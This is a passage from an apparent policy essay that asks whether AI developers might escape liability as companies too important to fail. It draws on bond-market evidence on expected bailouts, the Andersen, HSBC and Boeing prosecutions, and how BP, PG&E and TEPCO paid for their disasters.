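These studies don't settle how a guarantee would affect an AI developer, because a guarantee would give the developer more money but also reduce what its owners lose in a disaster. The money might help if the developer had been skipping safety tests it couldn't afford, but a developer that could already afford them would have no new reason to run them. Anthropic can probably pay for any safety test it wants, although it may be reluctant to spare the computers or delay a release.

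Companies with a guarantee also tend to borrow more. Friar made this point when she explained why OpenAI would like one. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard* found that banks that could expect help had more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw link debt to injuries. So a guarantee that made each dollar of debt cheaper could still leave the developer under more financial strain a few years later.

Plane crashes and workplace injuries happen often enough for managers to learn from them, and they lead to regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. An AI catastrophe might happen with no earlier accident to warn managers. A company with plenty of cash might therefore spend it on fixing the failures its customers complain about and neglect a rare disaster that would kill people who aren't its customers.

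### What a guarantee would look like in AI debt

In the past, investors seem to have expected rescues mainly in finance. Acharya and colleagues found no special treatment for large companies outside finance, though they note that carmakers such as General Motors may be an exception. Kelly and colleagues also applied their option test to the technology crash of 2000–2002, when technology shares fell about as far as bank shares later did. They found no sign that investors expected the government to step in. If lenders now expect a rescue of AI developers, that expectation would be new.

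Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of default each year, and lenders would lose half their money if it defaulted. They would need about 1% of extra interest, or 100 basis points, to cover the average loss. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the government would repay them, they would need only 50 points. If the chance of default then doubled to 4%, the developer would pay another 50 points, compared with another 100 if lenders expected no government help.

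A guarantee should therefore lower a company's borrowing costs and make them less sensitive to bad news. The first effect is hard to measure, because researchers would need to compare an AI developer with an equally risky company that nobody would rescue, and few companies resemble OpenAI. The second is more promising because, once a developer's shares and options trade publicly, researchers could estimate its risk of failure from their prices, as Falasconi did for banks, and see how much its bond prices respond to changes in that risk.

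Data-centre bonds could provide a larger sample. Some depend on rent from OpenAI or Anthropic, and others on rent from companies with similar finances that the government would have no reason to save. If bad news about AI lowered the prices of the first group less, lenders might be expecting a government rescue. A researcher would have to exclude bonds that a private company already protects, such as any that depend on the Kentucky leases backed by Google.

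Those protected bonds could still be useful for comparison. Acharya and colleagues compared bonds that banks had issued with an official government guarantee to similar bonds the same banks had issued without one. The price difference showed how much investors valued the guarantee. A researcher could make the same comparison if a data-centre owner had one bond with Google's backing and another without it, and both depended on the same tenant. A small difference would suggest either that lenders thought the tenant very safe or that they expected someone else to rescue it.

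### Using the news as a test

Friar's remark about a backstop and Sacks's promise of no bailout came a day apart in November 2025, so a researcher could study how markets reacted to each. If lenders had taken Friar's remark seriously, the cost of borrowing that depended on OpenAI for repayment should have fallen after it and risen after Sacks's reply. Because OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, the researcher would have to compare suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave with similar companies that relied less on OpenAI.

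But the remark could also have frightened lenders, because a company that asks for government help may need it. Friar withdrew the word within hours, so prices for the whole day would reflect both the remark and the retraction. A researcher would need to know when investors first read each story and what the headlines said, since O'Hara and Shaw found that a newspaper's version of an announcement can matter more to investors than the official one.

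If prices barely moved when Sacks spoke, lenders may never have expected a bailout, or they may have expected one all along and not believed him. To tell which, a researcher would also need to know whether OpenAI's suppliers were already borrowing unusually cheaply for their level of risk.

The talk in 2026 of the government taking shares in AI developers offers a second test, and it would help to look at bond and share prices together. A government that owns part of a company has more reason to save it, so the company's bonds should rise in price. Its shares could rise or fall, because private owners could benefit from the government's support but might end up with a smaller part of the company or with officials interfering in the business. If the bonds rose while the shares fell, investors might expect a rescue on AIG's terms, which protected creditors but gave the Treasury most of the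 company.

Researchers could also compare developers that seemed likely to get a government shareholder with those that didn't, much as O'Hara and Shaw compared banks on and off the Comptroller's list. If bond prices rose for the first group and fell for the second, general optimism about AI would be a poor explanation.

None of these events involves a safety failure, so researchers could use them to detect whether investors expect a rescue, but not whether investors expect the developer to be shielded from liability. To detect that second expectation, a researcher would need to see how prices moved after an accident serious enough to threaten the developer with bankruptcy.

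| What investors expect after the accident | Share price | Bond price |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and nobody rescues it | Large fall | Large fall |
| The government rescues lenders but not owners | Large fall | Little change |
| The law or officials block most claims | Smaller fall | Little change |

A developer's shares would probably fall after a safety failure even if it were completely shielded from liability, because customers might leave and regulators might delay new models. A researcher could separate that loss from the cost of damages by looking at how the shares moved on days when a court allowed victims' claims to proceed or legislators proposed to limit them. If a court unexpectedly let $300 billion of claims proceed against a developer worth $400 billion and its shares hardly moved, investors would be betting that the developer would never have to pay most of the money,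 whether or not they expected a bailout.

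## Have prosecutors gone easier on companies too important to lose?

Prosecutors can go easy on a company without spending public money, either by declining to charge it or by dropping a charge in return for a payment and a promise to behave better. American prosecutors have a lot of freedom to do this, and the collapse of an accounting firm in 2002 has influenced how they use it ever since.

### Arthur Andersen

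Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when Enron, an energy company it audited, collapsed in a fraud scandal. Andersen had destroyed documents about Enron. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how the firm and the Justice Department tried to negotiate a guilty plea. When the talks broke down, prosecutors charged the whole firm with one count of obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Clients had already begun to leave, and a convicted firm could not keep auditing public companies. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs.

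In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions had misstated the law on witness tampering, as O'Connell and Patry explain in *Andersen v. U.S.* By then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Many prosecutors concluded that charging a company could destroy it before the courts decided whether the charge was sound, and that most of the people hurt would have done nothing wrong.

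Deferred prosecution agreements seemed to offer an alternative to conviction. Prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company pays and meets set conditions, so the company avoids the legal consequences of a conviction. *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, an article in the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, notes that the Justice Department now makes these deals with major companies more often than it gets guilty pleas from them.

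Legal scholars disagree about whether the Arthur Andersen case justifies this leniency. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* argues that civil penalties would have been fairer and more efficient than prosecuting the whole firm, since a company can't go to prison or feel shame. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, the law professor Samuel Buell points out that Andersen was "already gravely wounded" by its ties to Enron, and that BP and Siemens both survived being branded criminals. Buell prefers an orderly settlement where one is possible. But if prosecutors would never charge a company that refused to settle, companies would have little reason to fear them.

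Andersen's clients moved to the other big audit firms, much as Sacks expects a failed AI developer's customers to move to its rivals. But only four big firms remained, which presumably gave prosecutors more reason to hesitate before charging another.

### HSBC and "too big to jail"

In December 2012 HSBC, a London-based bank, admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. The bank had also let through about $660 million of payments that sanctions prohibited, often after removing details that identified countries such as Iran. It agreed to pay about $1.92 billion under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors charged none of its executives.

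Much of what is known about that decision comes from *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report that Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee wrote from internal Treasury emails. The committee never adopted the report. The emails indicate that by early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. British regulators heard about the idea on a conference call and were alarmed.

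On September 10 George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting a systemically important bank could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia. On a call the next day, staff of the Comptroller of the Currency said they could not rule out a hearing on whether to revoke HSBC's American charter if it pleaded guilty. British regulators replied that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a "global financial disaster", though they did not specifically oppose a prosecution. The Justice Department's leaders wanted to know more about the consequences before deciding.

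On November 7 Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC's executives at which the Justice Department offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement. The offer was supposed to be final, but the bank negotiated for another month and won changes. Under the first draft, executives who failed a compliance review would have lost their whole bonus for the year. In the final version, this penalty applied only to senior executives and was no longer automatic.

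Holder told senators in March 2013 that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. After an outcry, he told a House committee in May that his remark had been misconstrued. He said that "banks are not too big to jail" and that prosecutors would bring any case they could prove, but repeated that they had to consider the innocent people a prosecution could hurt.

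The staff report accuses Holder of misleading Congress, but the emails cannot establish that. They came from the Treasury and show what other officials heard from prosecutors, but not why Holder made his decision. The Justice Department gave the committee none of its own records on the decision. Still, the recommendation, the warnings and Holder's first remark together make it hard to believe that the bank's importance played no part.

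The warnings may also have been exaggerated. When prosecutors asked the Treasury how a criminal case would affect the financial system, the Treasury said it could not offer a meaningful assessment. The most alarming forecast came from British officials, who had other reasons to object. Osborne complained that American authorities were treating British banks unfairly, and a Federal Reserve governor had told a Treasury official that the British regulator was going easy on banks at the industry's request.

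HSBC paid what was then a record penalty for such offences, which an analyst quoted in Rolling Stone estimated at about five weeks of the bank's income. If convicted, the bank might have lost its American business, which would have hurt its owners far more. A company that expects its importance to protect it from that outcome can treat the penalty as a large but affordable bill.

HSBC's importance also does not explain why prosecutors charged no individuals. *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, a paper on the case, points out that systemic risk comes from institutions, not from the people who work for them. HSBC could have replaced a convicted executive without losing its charter.

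### The criminal case against Boeing

Boeing is a closer match for an AI developer, because its offence concerned safety. It is the leading American maker of airliners and a large defence contractor (Bruno, 2025, *Boeing To Avoid Criminality In U.S. Deal For 737 MAX Crashes*). A Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the planes crashed because the pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to the flight-control software.

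On January 7, 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the software. It did not charge the company with causing the 346 deaths. Prosecutors could not easily bring the same fraud charge against an AI developer that had told regulators the truth about a dangerous model, or that had no regulator to report to.

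The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement on the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total (DW, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe*, 2021). According to PubKGroup, the department decided against an independent monitor because it blamed particular individuals rather than the whole company.

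Prosecutors had not consulted the families about the agreement. In February 2020 they told a family representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and the department later apologized for this. In 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' rights as crime victims, through a legal error rather than bad faith, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

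In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. That May the department announced that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent fraud. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which takes a pro-business view, called this "extraordinarily aggressive" and suggested that the Alaska Airlines incident had influenced the decision as much as any serious breach. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024).

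O'Connor rejected the plea on December 5, 2024. He objected that Boeing could veto the government's choice of monitor and that the department would consider diversity in choosing one. The two sides could have negotiated a new plea or gone to trial, which the court scheduled for June 2025. Instead, on May 29, 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to pursue a case at all, and so asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

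| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Outside oversight | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

The 2025 agreement gave the families another $444.5 million. In a filing quoted by ch-aviation (2025), the department argued that the deal would secure "substantial benefits from Boeing immediately" and avoid the risk of losing at trial. It also told the court that Boeing had made meaningful progress in preventing fraud, but did not mention the company's importance to aviation or defence.

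Some families wanted the case to end, but most opposed the deal, according to Manufacturing Dive. Those who objected in court made six main points. They argued that

- the department was trying to avoid a judge's review by signing the deal first;
- it could no longer bring the charge again if Boeing broke the deal, because the time limit had passed;
- Boeing would have no independent monitor;
- the fine was not the largest possible;
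- Boeing was in effect buying its way out of a conviction;
- and the supposed risk of losing at trial was baseless.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor found some of this persuasive. He agreed that the deal lacked the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He called the department's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The department had pointed out that a jury acquitted a Boeing pilot charged over the same software. O'Connor answered that the pilot had argued Boeing made him a scapegoat for its own failings, a defence consistent with the case against the company.

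Yet on November 6, 2025, O'Connor dismissed the charge. The law required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith, and he could not refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with them about the public interest.

The families appealed and lost on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately in 2025 and could still revive the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. It dismissed the challenge to the 2021 agreement as moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. It also held that it had no power to review the dismissal of the charge. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called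 it too late. On May 22, the court refused to rehear the case, and its ruling took effect on June 18, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Victims have more control over private lawsuits than over prosecutions. In August 2026, one widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility in civil court for the Ethiopian crash, as Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*.

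Boeing's importance to the country can't by itself explain why it escaped conviction. The country needed Boeing just as much in July 2024, when the Justice Department was ready to accept a plea that would have made it a convicted felon. By May 2025, a judge had rejected that plea and a new administration had taken office. Boeing's importance may have made the new officials more willing to settle.

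### Do convicted companies collapse?

The case for sparing important companies depends heavily on the fear that a conviction would destroy them. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested that fear by tracking publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, using law professor Brandon Garrett's database. An early draft covered 51 companies. Of these, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange and had not merged or changed their names. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff found that none did so because of its conviction.

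The sample excluded Andersen because it was a partnership. A more serious problem is that prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they gave deferred prosecution agreements to the most fragile ones, the convicted companies would be unusually likely to survive. The sample is also fairly small. Even if each conviction had a 5% chance of destroying the company, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 51 convictions would do so. Prosecutors might reasonably refuse to take a 5% risk of destroying a company like HSBC.

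Markoff proposes that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten a company's core business. Andersen's main business was auditing, and a convicted firm could not audit public companies. By contrast, a manufacturer that pleads guilty can usually keep selling its products. Markoff would therefore save deferred prosecution agreements for exceptional cases. He also notes that many guilty pleas required companies to improve their compliance. Prosecutors often give such improvements as a reason for preferring the agreements.

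Garrett's *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2019) suggests that leniency also depends on who is in office. It reports that the Obama administration imposed $14.15 billion in penalties on companies in its last 20 months, and that penalties fell under the first Trump administration. But a few very large cases can distort such totals, and the number of cases follows party lines less closely. Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) counts 80 successful prosecutions of companies in fiscal 2024, under President Biden, down 29% from the year before. *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, counts 74 negotiated settlements of corporate criminal cases in 2025, down from 99 in 2024.

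Companies in general have faced fewer cases or smaller penalties in some periods, but these trends don't show that important companies got better treatment than others that had done the same thing.

### Weak evidence, money or importance

Prosecutors can have good reasons to settle that are unrelated to a company's importance. The evidence may be weak, or a settlement may get money to victims years before a trial would.

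If prosecutors were lenient because their evidence was weak, they should be equally lenient with an unimportant company when their case is equally weak. Weak evidence doesn't explain the HSBC or Boeing deals well, because both companies admitted the facts. A confession doesn't prove that prosecutors had a strong case beforehand, since a company may confess only to avoid a conviction. But HSBC's prosecutors had considered demanding a guilty plea before offering the deal, and by 2025 the Justice Department had held Boeing's signed confession for four years.

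Prosecutors who mainly wanted money would forgo a conviction only if that brought in more or brought it in sooner. In HSBC's case, officials were already discussing penalties of close to $2 billion while a guilty plea was still possible, so the softer deal doesn't seem to have raised much more. Boeing's criminal penalty was the same with or without a conviction, but the 2025 agreement promised the crash victims' families $444.5 million without a trial, so securing payment is a more believable motive in that case.

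If prosecutors are lenient because a company is important, they should become more lenient after hearing how a conviction could harm other people, but should still be willing to charge the executives responsible. The HSBC case fits the first prediction but not the second. The best test would compare companies that committed similar offences and faced similar evidence, but whose collapse would do different amounts of damage. Researchers would need prosecutors' internal assessments to compare the strength of the evidence, and the Justice Department refused to give Congress those records even under subpoena.

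An AI developer would have a fairly weak claim to leniency under Markoff's test. The United States doesn't require developers to hold anything like a bank charter, so a conviction would not automatically stop them from selling their models. They could still lose government contracts, but the Defense Department expected that it could replace even Anthropic within about six months.

A developer's lawyers would have a better argument if the company needed to raise tens of billions of dollars a year. They could warn that a criminal charge would frighten its lenders, leave data centres unpaid for and set off a wider crash. Prosecutors would have to ask financial officials whether that was true. The Treasury could not answer that question in HSBC's case, and the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr has already warned that it is hard to know who would bear the losses on AI debt.

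## What happened when vital companies owed ruinous damages

HSBC and Boeing could afford the penalties prosecutors sought. Three other companies caused disasters so expensive that people doubted whether they could pay: the oil company BP, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. All three are still in business, but different people paid in each case.

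### BP and the Gulf oil spill

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and more than three million barrels of oil leaked out over nearly three months.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 might have let BP avoid much of the cost. It made companies pay for cleaning up a spill but capped other damages, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The cap didn't apply if a company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, but BP could have argued for years that it had done neither. Instead, BP promised not to use the cap. In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, it also agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims and stopped paying dividends for the rest of the year.

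BP probably gave up less than it seemed to when it waived the cap on its liability, because a federal judge later found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. But the judge ruled more than four years after the spill, and many fishermen and hotel owners could not have waited that long.

In 2015 BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle claims over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill by the federal government, five states and several hundred local bodies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. The settlement included a $5.5 billion pollution penalty and up to $8.8 billion for damage to nature. A BP subsidiary had already pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes, which cost it another $4 billion. By 2018 BP put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion, roughly four times its profit in the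 year before the accident.

The government did make some concessions. Under the judge's findings, the pollution penalty could have reached about $13.7 billion, and the government settled for less than it might have collected in court, according to an NPR report carried by WFDD. BP also got about 16 years to pay, according to ECO Magazine, so it could cover much of the bill from future earnings. In return, BP's parent company guaranteed the payments. Without that guarantee, the subsidiary might have gone bankrupt and left the rest of BP's wealth untouched. Victims of a disaster involving a Google DeepMind model would want the same guarantee from Alphabet.

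In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts, although BP was one of the American military's largest fuel suppliers. The ban was easier for the government to tolerate because BP kept its existing contracts and continued to deliver fuel. BP sued, and the British government supported it in court, much as British officials had spoken up for HSBC. The agency lifted the ban in March 2014 in exchange for five years of outside checks on BP's ethics and safety. Within a week BP was bidding for new drilling rights in the Gulf.

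BP's shares lost about half their value within ten weeks of the explosion, and its chief executive, Tony Hayward, left that autumn. Prosecutors charged two BP supervisors from the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges.

BP's case is the best evidence that a government can make a very large company pay for a disaster. BP paid more than three times the $20 billion that Trout used to test AI companies, and nobody rescued it. But BP could earn the money from oil fields around the world that the spill hadn't affected. Alphabet could similarly rely on its advertising business. OpenAI would have to earn the money by selling AI models, possibly including the one that had caused the disaster.

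BP's payment also depended heavily on its wealth, its gross negligence and pressure from the president. Congress never removed the cap. Officials raised it only for inflation, to about $134 million in 2014. If a smaller company caused a similar spill through ordinary carelessness, without breaking any federal rule, fishermen might recover very little.

### PG&E and the victims who became shareholders

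PG&E supplies power to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Its equipment started several destructive fires in 2017, and in November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California courts make utilities pay for fires that their equipment starts, even if the utilities were not negligent. PG&E expected more than $30 billion in claims and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

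PG&E kept supplying electricity throughout its 17 months in bankruptcy. It cut off power to millions of people in October 2019 to prevent fires in high winds, not because it had run out of money. American bankruptcy law lets a company hold off its creditors while it keeps operating, so a vital service can survive without a government rescue.

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The fine was about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and prosecutors charged no executives. PG&E was already on probation for crimes connected with a gas explosion that killed eight people in 2010. Markoff found that convicted companies usually survive, and PG&E did, but its first conviction didn't prevent the later deaths.

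To leave bankruptcy, PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for the fires. KERO's *PG&E emerges from bankruptcy* lists $11 billion for insurers and $1 billion for cities and counties. The insurers and governments got cash, while the fire victims had to take part of their settlement in company shares, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Sacramento Bee's *CA wildfire victims may not get full payment on PG&E claims* (2022) reports that a trust for the victims received $6.75 billion in cash and 477 million shares, more than a fifth of the company.

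PG&E had told victims that the total would be $13.5 billion. That total depended on the shares being worth another $6.75 billion, or about $14 each. Each $1 change in the share price changed the value of the victims' shares by $477 million. United Policyholders records that the shares were trading at around $10 in the summer of 2021, which left the trust about $2 billion short.

The shares gave people who had lost their homes a financial interest in the company responsible. In July 2021, while the trust still held all its shares, PG&E equipment started the Dixie Fire, for which the company had paid out $1.9 billion by the end of 2025. Investors who expected such costs would pay less for PG&E's shares, so a new fire could reduce the compensation for an old one. A large fine could do the same. If an AI developer paid its victims in shares, they might lose money whenever a regulator delayed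 one of its models, even if the delay made everyone safer.

The trustees gambled that PG&E would recover and waited to sell its shares at a better price. They got one, but victims had to wait too. The trust sold its first 40 million shares for a little over $12 each, according to ABC30's *PG&E's trust to pay wildfire victims is millions short*. The last 67.7 million sold for $1.2 billion in December 2023, or nearly $18 each, by which time the trust had raised a total of more than $14 billion (InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments to PG&E*).

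The Fire Victim Trust (2026) still could not pay victims in full. It valued their claims at $19.57 billion, and its final distribution, in October 2026, brought each victim's total to 71.25% of what it had decided they were owed. The insurers had settled for less, about 55% of their claims, but they received it immediately and in cash.

Owners in an American bankruptcy normally keep nothing unless the creditors are paid in full or agree to accept less. PG&E's owners kept their shares because the victims had voted to accept the $13.5 billion deal before anyone had assessed their claims individually. The victims ended up more than $5 billion short. The owners also lost money on shares that had cost about $70 before the 2017 fires, and their stake became much smaller because the company issued so many new shares.

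The federal disaster agency, FEMA, had also wanted part of the victims' trust to cover its emergency spending. According to RTO Insider's *PG&E Resolves Dispute with Fire Victims, FEMA*, the agency dropped the claim, which removed an obstacle to PG&E's exit from bankruptcy. BP, by contrast, repaid the government for its emergency work. A government can charge a rich company for such help without hurting anyone else, but if the company has only a fixed sum to hand over, paying the government leaves less for the victims.

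### A fund for the next fire

PG&E's bankruptcy alarmed lenders to California's other big utilities, because any of them might start the next fire. In July 2019 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054, which set up the California Wildfire Fund with about $21 billion. Customers pay half through a charge on their bills, and the utilities' shareholders pay the rest. Shareholders had put in $9.3 billion by June 2025, according to the fund's *2025 Annual Report*. PG&E could join only if it left bankruptcy by the end of June 2020, so the victims were negotiating against a deadline.

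If a utility's equipment starts a fire, the utility covers roughly the first $1 billion of claims, mostly through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. The utility must repay the fund only if state regulators decide it acted unreasonably, and then normally only up to 20% of what its shareholders have invested in its power lines and related equipment. If that limit were $4 billion and bad maintenance caused a fire with $15 billion in claims, the fund would pay $14 billion and get $4 billion back. The remaining $10 billion would come from money that customers and the shareholders of all three big utilities had paid in.

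In exchange, the utilities accepted safety conditions. To get a safety certificate each year, a utility must have an approved fire-prevention plan, a safety committee on its board, and executive pay that depends partly on safety. A utility loses the limit on repayment if it lacks a valid certificate or consciously disregarded safety. These conditions give managers a reason to take precautions, which a cap alone would not. However, regulators also presume that a certified utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt, so a company with good paperwork but badly maintained power lines could benefit.

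In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles, and officials feared that claims against another utility, Southern California Edison, would empty the fund. Legislators added $18 billion that September, again half from customers and half from shareholders, and extended the scheme to 2045.

California's wildfire fund shields utilities from liability, and they got it because they were important. Legislators worried that if one fire could bankrupt a utility, no utility could borrow cheaply enough to maintain its network. OpenAI's lawyers could make much the same argument about data centres. PG&E went through bankruptcy over fires it had already caused, and its importance reduced what it might owe for later fires much more than what it owed for those.

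### TEPCO and unlimited liability

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011, three reactors melted down at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and many thousands of people had to leave their homes. Japanese law makes a nuclear plant's operator liable for all the harm from an accident, even if it was not at fault, with no cap on the total like the one in US law. The Japanese law has an exception for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government refused to apply it.

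TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation by March 2026, or about $80 billion at mid-2025 exchange rates. About two-thirds went to residents and businesses and the rest to decontamination. TEPCO expects the total to reach ¥13.8 trillion, about four times its market value before the accident. These figures come from a November 2026 report by Japan's Board of Audit, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarized. Removing the fuel and dismantling the plant will cost at least another ¥5.8 trillion.

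No private company of TEPCO's size could have paid that. In May 2011 the government announced a support scheme, and in August parliament passed the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), which created a state-backed fund. An analyst quoted in The Electricity Forum's *TEPCO establishes compensation plan* thought the scheme needed to keep electricity on, calm financial markets and compensate the victims. Bankruptcy would have made compensation harder, because Japanese law put TEPCO's bondholders ahead of the victims.

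When TEPCO has compensation to pay, it asks the fund for money. The fund exchanges special government bonds for cash and gives the cash to TEPCO as a grant, so TEPCO doesn't have to record a debt that would make it insolvent. The government borrows the cash from banks, and the fund repays it over several decades. TEPCO had made 167 such requests by March 2026, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026).

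Some of the repayment comes from TEPCO's competitors. Japan's nuclear operators together pay the fund ¥195 billion a year, of which TEPCO pays ¥68 billion. TEPCO also makes an extra payment that depends on its financial performance. It paid nothing extra for 2022, when it lost money, and ¥230 billion for 2023. Even if everything goes to plan, TEPCO's payments will cover only about a third of the ¥15.4 trillion that the government has set aside.

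Another ¥4 trillion is supposed to come from selling TEPCO shares. In 2012 the fund put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and received a majority of the votes. To raise that much, it would have to sell the shares at ¥1,500 each, but their average price in the 2025 financial year was ¥615. So the government, like PG&E's victims, recovers its money only if the company prospers.

The auditors calculated that the government would get its money back in 2050 if TEPCO met its targets, and in 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's extra payments stayed the same. In 2013 they had estimated that recovering just ¥5 trillion would take up to 31 years (The Japan Times, 2013). Taxpayers also pay the interest, which cost only ¥51 billion up to March 2026 because Japanese interest rates were close to zero for most of the period. At the rate the government was paying by then, the interest would cost about ¥102 billion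 a year.

TEPCO lost ¥454 billion in the year to March 2026, mainly because of decommissioning costs (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss*, 2026). It needs about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning. In December it was considering letting outside companies buy a majority of its non-nuclear businesses (*TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz*, 2026). It plans to grow partly by selling more electricity to data centres.

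TEPCO's shareholders lost most of the value of their shares, but its lenders didn't have to write off any loans. A share that cost about ¥2,100 just before the earthquake had lost more than 90% of its value by 2012, and in 2025 it was still about 70% below its pre-earthquake price. TEPCO has paid no dividend to ordinary shareholders since the accident.

TEPCO's president resigned in 2011, and a group of shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, then worth $97 billion (Fortune (2022)). They could not have paid the full amount, but the order would have taken everything they had. The Tokyo High Court overturned it in June 2025, and the shareholders said they would appeal. A government assessment had warned of the danger of a large tsunami in 2002, but the High Court held that the executives could not have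 foreseen the one that struck, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Japanese courts have also acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence.

The case shows how much the liability rule can matter after an unprecedented accident. TEPCO had to pay whether or not it had been careless. Its executives avoided liability because the shareholders had to prove that they had been careless, and judges thought the warnings too uncertain. The head of an AI company could likewise argue that today's warnings of AI catastrophe are too uncertain.

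Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one in June 2022 that the state was not liable to the evacuees, as JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reported. Lower courts have followed that ruling. In September 2026, a court in Osaka rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees, who had sought ¥2.9 billion in damages. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about ¥90 million (Zhang, 2026, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua).

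### Can there be both a backlash and a rescue?

After Fukushima, Japan had both a backlash and a bailout, which Trout argues partly exclude each other. The backlash was one of the strongest any industry has faced, and the government shut down reactors and set up a stricter safety regulator. It also rescued TEPCO, the company responsible, within five months of the accident.

The backlash made the rescue more expensive. TEPCO's undamaged reactors could have earned money for compensation, but while they stood idle, the company had to buy fuel for other power stations. The government now needs TEPCO to make a profit, and restarting its reactors is one way to do that.

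Trout's argument is still partly right, because shareholders who expected to lose most of their money would have good reason to want a safe company. But lenders who saw TEPCO's lenders get their money back would have little reason to ask about safety. The public was furious with BP as well, and BP got no rescue because it didn't need one. So public anger alone is a poor guide to whether a government will step in.

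A government could respond to an AI catastrophe in the same way, by banning a type of model while supporting the company that made it. The government would then have to find another way for the company to earn the money it owed.

### What the three cases have in common

| | BP | PG&E | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $65 billion | More than $25 billion in settlements | ¥11.7 trillion in compensation so far |
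| Who bore it | BP's owners | PG&E's owners, insurers and victims | TEPCO, other nuclear operators and taxpayers |
| Bankruptcy | No | Yes | No |
| Worst loss to shareholders | About half, partly recovered | Most of their investment | More than 90%, partly recovered, with no dividends since |
| Law afterwards | Damages cap still in place | Cap on what utilities repay for later fires | State-backed fund, stricter regulator |

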